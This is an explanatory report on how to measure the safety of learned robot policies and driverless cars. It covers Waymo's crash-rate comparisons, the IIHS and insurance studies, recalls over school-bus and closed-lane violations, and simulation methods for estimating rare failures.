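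In one study, researchers tested three robot policies on four basic tasks and 55 variations, running each policy five times on every task and variation, for 885 trials in total. The policies struggled with most types of change. They usually did better with visual changes than with changes that required new movements, though a different camera angle caused problems. They often failed when instructions were rephrased or less direct, even though all three were built on language models.

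Success with one category of change was a poor predictor of success with another. Scores for different visual changes had an average correlation of 0.84, but the average correlation between categories was only 0.02. These correlations are rough because so few policies were tested, but they suggest that a robot that handles new colours well could still fail with a heavier object. The distribution shifts in the Toyota trials' simulations were mainly visual, so the trials' results under shift may not extend to other kinds of change.

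Five trials are too few to say much about any single variation, since five successes out of five are consistent with a true success rate as low as 57%. The tests also left out changes that the camera can't detect, such as an object's weight, friction or fragility. Only two of the 15 earlier projects the researchers compared had included these. This is a serious gap for safety because these properties affect whether a robot drops or crushes what it is holding. The researchers stopped a trial if the robot reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, but they reported only success rates, so the results don't show how often failures were dangerous.

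### One fault in a whole fleet

Cars that run the same software might all make the same mistake at the same moment, unlike human drivers, who misjudge junctions independently. A faulty update, a map error or unusual weather could affect a whole fleet in this way, and the average crash rate per mile doesn't show this risk.

Two hypothetical fleets each average two crashes a month. In the first, crashes happen independently. In the second, a shared defect has a 1% chance each month of causing 200 crashes, and there are no other crashes. The second fleet could overwhelm a city's hospitals, but it has a 79% chance of going two years without a crash, in which case it would look safer than the first.

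Statisticians describe the link between failures with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If each of $N$ cars has a probability $p$ of failing in a given hour, the variance of the number of failures is

$$N\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For 2,500 cars and a correlation of 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 26, so the standard deviation, or typical spread, is about five times what it would be if the cars were independent. An hour of driving by the whole fleet provides only as much information about the failure rate as an hour of driving by about 96 independent cars. Adding cars barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent cars can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 100. To learn more, the developer has to observe the fleet for longer and in more varied conditions.

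Developers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few cars first. This works for defects that appear quickly, but a defect that matters only in heavy snow could reach the whole fleet before the first snowfall.

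## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Crash records measure real harm in actual use, which no laboratory trial can do. Researchers divide the number of driverless-car crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. They first have to make the two rates comparable, because companies report driverless cars' crashes and police record everyone else's under different rules, and the two groups drive on a different mix of streets.

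*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist asks researchers to match crash definitions and driving conditions, report uncertainty and document limitations. Where doubt remains, they should test how much it affects the results or choose the option that understates the driverless cars' safety. Its authors came from universities, the reinsurer Swiss Re, the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The advice is sound, although some of its authors worked for companies whose crash records it would help researchers judge.

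### How to build the human benchmark

US companies must report crashes that involve an automated driving system to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact, even scrapes that human drivers would not usually report to the police. Researchers therefore count only crashes of a given severity, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag, and divide that count by the miles driven without a human driver.

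To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of traffic volume from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Human crash rates should count crashed vehicles, not crashes, when they are compared with the rates of driverless fleets. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's rate is calculated like each driver's, because it includes only the miles driven by the fleet's own cars. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look almost twice as dangerous if researchers compared it with the lower figure.

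The next step is to adjust for location. Waymo reweights the human crash rates to match the places where its own cars drive, much as the delivery robot's operator could reweight old test results for a contract with more night work. It does this with map cells of about half a square mile. If $w_i$ is the number of driverless miles in cell $i$, $c_i$ the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes there, and $m_i$ the number of human miles, the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the fleet's miles is

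$$E = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

Here $u$ is the share of crashes that never reach police records. NHTSA estimates it at 32% for crashes with injuries, so Waymo multiplies the injury benchmark by about 1.47. It does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes. If the fleet had $O$ crashes, the reduction is $1 - O/E$.

In data up to July 2024, Waymo (2025) found that adjusting for location alone raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, because its cars drove more in the areas where people crash most.

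### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table includes every crash of the stated kind, whoever caused it. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
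| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are very few, so the 95% needs an interval. If the true average over that distance were 0.62 crashes, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. If it were 8.77, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both limits by 58 gives

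$$\frac{0.62}{58} \approx 1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8.77}{58} \approx 15\%,$$

so the data are consistent with 85 to 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. The same calculation for pedestrian injury crashes gives 84 to 97% fewer. These intervals treat the benchmark as exact. That is reasonable as far as chance is concerned, because the human figures come from billions of miles, but the intervals don't allow for mistakes in the adjustments.

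The count of three may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify injuries as serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Waymo's figures to December 2025 also imply three serious crashes, against about 38 expected. In the next six months the fleet drove another 100 million miles, and the count didn't rise. At the fleet's earlier rate, the chance of that was about one in six, so it may have been luck, but some recent crashes may also be awaiting police reports. If three more turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval of 77 to 96%.

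The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

The method comes from papers by Waymo's own researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo has since applied the method to nearly five times that distance in its quarterly updates, which don't go through peer review.

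### Why IIHS found a smaller reduction

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study submitted to a journal, compares the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate (confidence interval 60 to 75%).

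Waymo corrects for under-reporting by raising the human figures, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless crashes that a human driver would not have reported. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which covered several companies and included supervised tests. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

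Without this filter, Waymo's 372 driverless crashes would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.06. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were a definite "yes", and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be cautious, as the RAVE checklist recommends.

The 68% is lower than Waymo's own figures mainly because it includes crashes that only damaged property. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is less exact than it looks, since the underlying rates differ by a factor of about 2.5:

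| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

IIHS left out many of the fleet's minor injuries, such as complaints of pain from people who then left the scene. It also did not correct for unreported human crashes or adjust for the streets where Waymo drives most. These choices happen to roughly cancel out. The large reduction under two quite different methods is still reassuring.

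The results for single cities are less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is too uncertain to mean much, because it is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles and its interval runs from 87% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

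The 35% reduction in San Francisco comes from 25 Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58%. The human benchmark is probably also too low, because Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Californian police records also systematically miss crashes without injuries, according to Waymo's release notes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data give a reduction of 76% in San Francisco, though from only five Waymo crashes.

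In Phoenix, by contrast, minor collisions may inflate the human crash rate, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage to the police was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for this in their main results.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. People usually claim against whoever they think caused the crash, so these claims reflect blame better than a count of all crashes does.

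The first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues in *Heliyon* (2024), covered 3.8 million miles. It found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general.

Waymo's cars are newer than most, and recent models often have automatic emergency braking and other safety features, which could explain some of the difference in crash rates. In the second study, Swiss Re also compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's rate of property claims was still 86% lower and its rate of injury claims 90% lower, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

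Insurance claims are an imperfect measure too, because some arrive long after a crash, and a large company may attract or settle claims differently from a private driver. Waymo employees helped write both studies, so the results are not fully independent of the company.

### Which way the biases run

The correction for under-reporting favours Waymo if it is too large. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Removing the location adjustment as well would leave about 66%, assuming that adjustment still raises the human crash rate by 29%. That figure is probably too low, since human drivers fail to report many injuries and robotaxis spend more time in busy areas. But the 32% under-reporting rate is a national estimate, and reporting may be better or worse in Waymo's cities. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments,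 so any under-reporting by human drivers there makes its cars look worse than they are.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is appropriate for measuring how road safety would change if Waymo replaced average driving, but not for comparing the cars with a sober, attentive person. Nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk, so researchers can't remove drunk drivers from the benchmark. If, for example, impaired drivers caused half of all serious crashes while driving a negligible share of the miles, excluding them would lower the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 29, and Waymo's three would still be a reduction of about 90%.

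Not accounting for time of day probably makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hour because official traffic figures are annual averages. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This could be because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, but without mileage by hour, it could also be because they do relatively badly in the dark.

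Both studies exclude freeways from the human figures, which is fair as long as the driverless miles also come from ordinary streets. The result then doesn't apply to freeways, where a crash is likely to happen at higher speed. IIHS found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

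Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. But empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag crashes, which was 82%, the same as for injury crashes, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. Empty cars could still reduce the safety benefit per passenger trip, because a robotaxi drives extra miles between customers.

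Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police records treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is consistent, but it would hide the problem if driverless cars provoked more crashes around them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, this crash would not count, even if the Waymo's behaviour contributed to it.

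It is harder to tell which way company authorship might bias the results. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations, since most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. The crash reports are public, and NHTSA can act against a company that fails to file them, but outsiders have no comparable way to check the mileage. Even IIHS had to use Waymo's own figure. Overstated mileage could explain the whole reduction in injury crashes only if Waymo were overstating it more than fivefold, which seems very unlikely. Smaller choices that happen to favor the company are a more realistic concern.

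Publishing the underlying data has helped with those problems. The first version of Waymo's website left crashes with a reported injury of unknown severity out of its injury count. In October 2024, Waymo changed several of its methods and thanked two outside readers whose comments had prompted some of the changes. One change added a handful of the omitted crashes to the injury count.

Waymo follows the RAVE checklist well in matching crash definitions, documenting its methods and reporting uncertainty, but less well in describing exactly what it tested. Its headline figures combine every software version since 2020, although more than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

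Some of the biases overstate the reduction in injury crashes and others understate it, but none looks large enough to eliminate it. It seems well established that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It is less certain whether the true reduction is nearer 65% or 85%.

### What can be said about deaths

At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars without a human driver:

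- **San Francisco, January 2025:** A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* reports that police arrested the Tesla's driver.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025:** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo. Another vehicle then struck and killed him, and its driver fled. In Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), a company spokesperson says the car was turning right and giving way to a pedestrian.

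Both crashes appear to meet Waymo's criteria for "serious injury or worse", which would make them two of the three in the table. They count even though someone else hit the Waymo from behind each time, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. As a rough estimate, that rate would produce about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes have a confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2, which is consistent with anything from 96% fewer to about 20% more than human drivers. The benchmark is also crude because it covers whole urban areas and excludes Atlanta.

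If the fleet has no further fatal crashes, the upper limit will fall below the human rate at about 330 million miles. Waymo recently drove about 50 million miles in three months, so it could reach that distance before the end of 2026. RAND's mileage estimates suggest that showing *how much* safer the cars are would take far longer.

A 95% fall in serious injuries does not mean that deaths have fallen by the same amount. The RAVE checklist warns against this inference because minor and severe crashes may have different causes. A large reduction in deaths is plausible, since speeding and drunk driving are two of the main causes of road deaths and Waymo's cars avoid both. But a rare software fault that led to a few very severe crashes could offset that reduction while hardly changing the injury figures.

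### Companies that don't publish their mileage

None of this shows how safe other companies' driverless cars are. Operators in the United States have to report crashes but not miles driven, and Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for Tesla's or Zoox's robotaxis.

Before Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in 2023, they had 41 crashes that IIHS classed as police-reportable or possibly so. That count can't be compared with the human crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove. The rate would be about 8 crashes per million miles, twice the human rate, if they had driven 5 million miles, but about 2 per million, half the human rate, if they had driven 20 million. The IIHS data also include ten such crashes for Zoox, but those happened with a person in the car to supervise, so they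 would be weak evidence about its driverless service even if the mileage were known.

Miles driven with driver-assistance systems, such as those in many Teslas, can't substitute for driverless miles, because the resulting crash rate reflects the system and its human supervisor together. The human prevents some of the crashes the system would otherwise cause, but other crashes happen because the human stops paying attention.

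Chinese companies operate large robotaxi services, but NHTSA's reporting rules don't cover crashes on Chinese roads. To compare these services with human drivers, researchers would need the total distance driven, a record of every crash above a stated severity, and a benchmark for human drivers in the same districts, since a US benchmark would reflect different roads, traffic and police practices.

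Teoh and colleagues recommend that US regulators require companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want one clear record per crash. They had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis. They don't think researchers can keep reading every crash description by hand as fleets grow.

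## What incident reports and recalls reveal

An incident report can explain why a particular crash happened, which a crash rate averaged over millions of miles rarely does. In May 2026 a Waymo car reached a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car recognised the signal to stop and waited at the line, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove off without a new signal and hit another vehicle. Waymo concluded that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight.

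That collision shows that the fault existed and gives a plausible cause, but it can't show how common the fault was. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause, though its cars may have set off too early at other junctions without hitting anything.

The size of a recall doesn't indicate how many incidents led to it. In a US recall, a manufacturer tells NHTSA about a safety defect and provides a remedy, which for Waymo is usually a software update to cars it owns. Because the affected cars share the same software, Waymo lists all of them in its filings and estimates that 100% have the defect. A recall of 3,000 cars can therefore follow from a dozen incidents.

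### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until children have got on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its cars' failure to do this to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars were already designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car that had stopped for a bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring.

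NHTSA learned from the press that a Waymo car in Georgia had come out of a side street and turned left around the front of a stopped school bus, near children who were getting off. When the agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought other incidents were likely, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

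Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had a longer list of violations because its buses carry cameras. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 school bus violations there (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five had happened in November, after Waymo told the district about software updates, though some cars may not have received the final fix by then. In one case, the district said a car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles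 on 10 December.

The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23 and districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides while children travel to and from school.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It asked a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus during the same stop.

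The November update could have worked as designed without preventing this violation. It stopped the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but in this case the software did wait, and a person gave it the wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

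### What would show whether the fix worked

The recall amounts to a before-and-after test without a control group, because Waymo changed the software in every car within two weeks. Other changes around the same time could also explain a rise or fall in violations. Waymo's fleet grew, schools closed for holidays, and people paid more attention to its cars near buses.

Even Austin's figures are hard to interpret. The district recorded 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year and four in the next six or so school weeks. The drop may be chance, since there would be about a one-in-ten probability of so few violations in the second period even if the underlying weekly rate had stayed the same. Those four also can't be most of the incidents NHTSA refers to, so the others must have happened elsewhere or later, unless the agency counts incidents differently.

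Waymo's claim about citations is good evidence that something changed. The 12 citations before the fix came in about seven weeks. At that rate, there would have been more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, so chance alone can't explain a count of zero. But the change could have been in the cars' behaviour, in how often they met school buses or in how often police issued citations. The first violation that Waymo found led to no citation. Even if the cars did improve, the improvement may have come from a later change rather than from the update that Waymo recalled its cars to install.

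To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, along with the software version and the role of remote assistance in every incident. If the cars passed 20 of 10,000 stopped buses before the fix and 20 of 40,000 after it, the number of violations would be the same, but the rate would have fallen by three quarters. As in the robot trials, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 23,500 encounters with each version.

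Human drivers at the same bus stops could serve as a control group. If bus cameras showed that violations per stop had halved for Waymo's cars but stayed the same for human drivers, holidays and changes in bus routes would be unlikely explanations. Both versions were also on the road together for 12 days during the gradual installation in November. But at the earlier rate, the whole fleet would have received only about three citations in that time, too few for a useful comparison.

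### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless rides on California's freeways in November 2025. Before then, its cars had trouble with roadworks, a problem NHTSA included in an investigation it opened in May 2024. Asianet Newsable (2025) reported that the agency closed the case in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls.

The table's spring events come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the rest come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which drew them from the November recall documents.

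| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or roadworks | Waymo's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight | Narrowed the operating domain on 6 November |
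| 9 November | Three | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past closure signs at freeway entry ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, either because the software failed to recognise the roadworks or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update improved recognition, changed those priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways within days.

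A single entry after the update is enough to show that this fix was incomplete. The three entries on 9 November show the same about the restrictions Waymo had introduced three days earlier. It is harder to tell whether the update helped at all. The filings list 13 entries before it and 11 after, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. The cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn, so comparing the two periods would require their freeway miles and the number of closures they met.

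The entries also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. Because the cars share their software, the 24 entries give less information than 24 independent failures would.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". It cited the entries of 5 November and a Waymo's attempt the next day to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in other states too.

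On 19 November Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes and a separate one for the hand-signal fault, which it had already corrected. At the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy for closed lanes, and for now the cars stay off freeways. Waymo had taken a similar approach to flooded roads in the spring, when it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix (NHTSA, 2026). Such limits can protect people immediately, but they don't show that the software can handle the conditions it now avoids.

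### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It happened during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

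Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. The company estimated, using its own model of a fully attentive human driver, that a person in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14. If that estimate is right, the car's quick reaction made a large difference, because an impact at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times the energy of one at 6.

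But the claim concerns what happened after the child appeared, and NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand. For a car that brakes with deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$,

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{start}}^2 - 2ad.$$

On Waymo's figures, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. Equally hard braking from the same point would have stopped a car approaching at 15 miles per hour before it reached the child, because $15^2$ is only 225. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might well have slowed to that speed. The model driver is therefore a good benchmark for the car's reaction time but a poor one for the safety of its approach speed.

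### Cars stalled in a power cut

A failure can also disrupt a city without causing a crash. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first send remote staff a confirmation request. Waymo said the power cut caused a surge in these requests. Cars blocked traffic while they waited at junctions for a response, and the company suspended its service.

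A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have missed this failure, because all the cars shared a remote service with too little capacity. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive each minute, 500 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next request will take five minutes to reach someone. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. To judge how serious the problem was, outsiders would also need to know how many cars stalled, for how long, and whether they delayed any emergency vehicles.

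### Why few injuries and many violations are compatible

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, The Robot Report noted. The recall doesn't contradict this claim, because most violations happen when no one is in the car's path. Waymo's cars could also avoid many of the crashes that people cause by speeding or driving drunk, while still misjudging unusual situations that most people handle easily.

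Known violations are also too rare to have much effect on the fleet's injury rate. The school districts' counts and the freeway filings add up to about 50 violations. If one in 20 had injured someone, the fleet would have had two or three injury crashes on top of the 183 it had by June 2026. Human drivers would have had about 1,000, so the reduction would have looked almost the same. But if those two or three crashes had caused serious injuries, the fleet's count of serious crashes would have nearly doubled from three.

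A run of harmless violations doesn't prove that the behaviour is safe either. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes, but that record is consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. In the school-bus recall, Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Detection helps less when a child runs out from behind the bus, as the child in Santa Monica ran out from behind the SUV. Traffic rules require drivers to stop before anyone is in danger, so a car that breaks them has only its reactions to prevent a collision.

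Raw crash counts can also overstate risk when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but crashes per million miles fell.

### Injuries from learned robots

Much less is known about injuries from other robots that run on learned policies. US employers must report work-related deaths to OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, along with injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. They don't have to say whether the robot followed a fixed program or a learned policy, so a report that an arm struck a worker may not show what was controlling it. Employers don't have to report near misses, and NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't cover delivery robots on pavements.

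Accounts of near misses therefore tend to come from videos or lawsuits. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company. He alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Figure rejected his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the allegation about the door is true, the robot was strong enough to injure someone badly, but it would still be unclear whether the learned policy, the motor controller or a person caused the movement.

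A useful injury report would identify the controller and its software version, describe what the robot was doing, and record whether a person had taken over. To estimate a harm rate, researchers would also need to know how many hours robots of that kind had worked within reach of people.

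## Simulation as a way to estimate rare failures

Crash records and incident reports become available only after a machine has started working among people. A developer can use a simulator to estimate a failure rate before release, without endangering anyone. The estimate can still be wrong if the developer runs too few simulations or chooses the wrong conditions, or if the simulator differs from the real world in ways that more runs would not reveal.

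### Plain random simulation

The simplest method is to draw conditions at random from a model of ordinary use, such as the positions, speeds and manoeuvres of nearby cars, then run the policy in each and count the failures. If a run fails with probability $P$, the standard error of the estimate after $n$ runs, as a share of $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}.$$

Since $nP$ is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If a failure happens once in a million runs, observing that many takes about 100 million runs. If each run simulates a minute of driving at real-time speed, 1,000 processors would need about ten weeks, and the developer would have to repeat the runs after every software update.

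### Importance sampling

Almost all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than they are in the world, then correcting for the difference. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of conditions $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ the density the tester uses instead. The failure probability is an integral over the set $F$ of conditions that lead to failure, and multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves it unchanged:

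$$P = \int_F p(x)\,dx = \int_F \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

The tester can therefore draw conditions from $q$ and count each failure as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure instead of one. The delivery robot's operator used the same kind of weights to adjust old test results for more night work, but here the tester chooses the new mix of conditions.

In a toy example, a machine fails whenever $x$, a standard normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, exceeds 5. Here $x$ might measure how hard the car in front brakes. The true failure probability is 2.9 in ten million, so plain simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error.

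Now the tester draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 5. About half the runs fail, and each failure gets the weight

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = e^{-5x + 12.5}.$$

A failure at $x = 5$ counts as one 268,000th of a failure, and one at $x = 6$ as one 40-millionth. If $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the variance of a single run, divided by the square of the true probability, is

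$$\frac{e^{25}\,\bar\Phi(10)}{\bar\Phi(5)^2} - 1 \approx 5.7.$$

Dividing by $0.1^2$ gives about 570 runs, some 600,000 times fewer than before.

### How a precise estimate can miss half the risk

Suppose the machine also fails when $x$ is below −5, perhaps because the car in front accelerates away and the software misreads the gap. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 in ten million. A tester who doesn't know about the second kind of failure still draws from a distribution centred on 5, where a value below −5 occurs about once in $10^{23}$ runs. After 570 runs, the tester reports 2.9 in ten million with a standard error of 10% and sees no sign of a problem in the data.

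The method is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average to the right value if a tester repeated the experiment forever. That average depends on failures below −5, which would each carry a weight of more than $10^{16}$ but in practice never appear in the sample.

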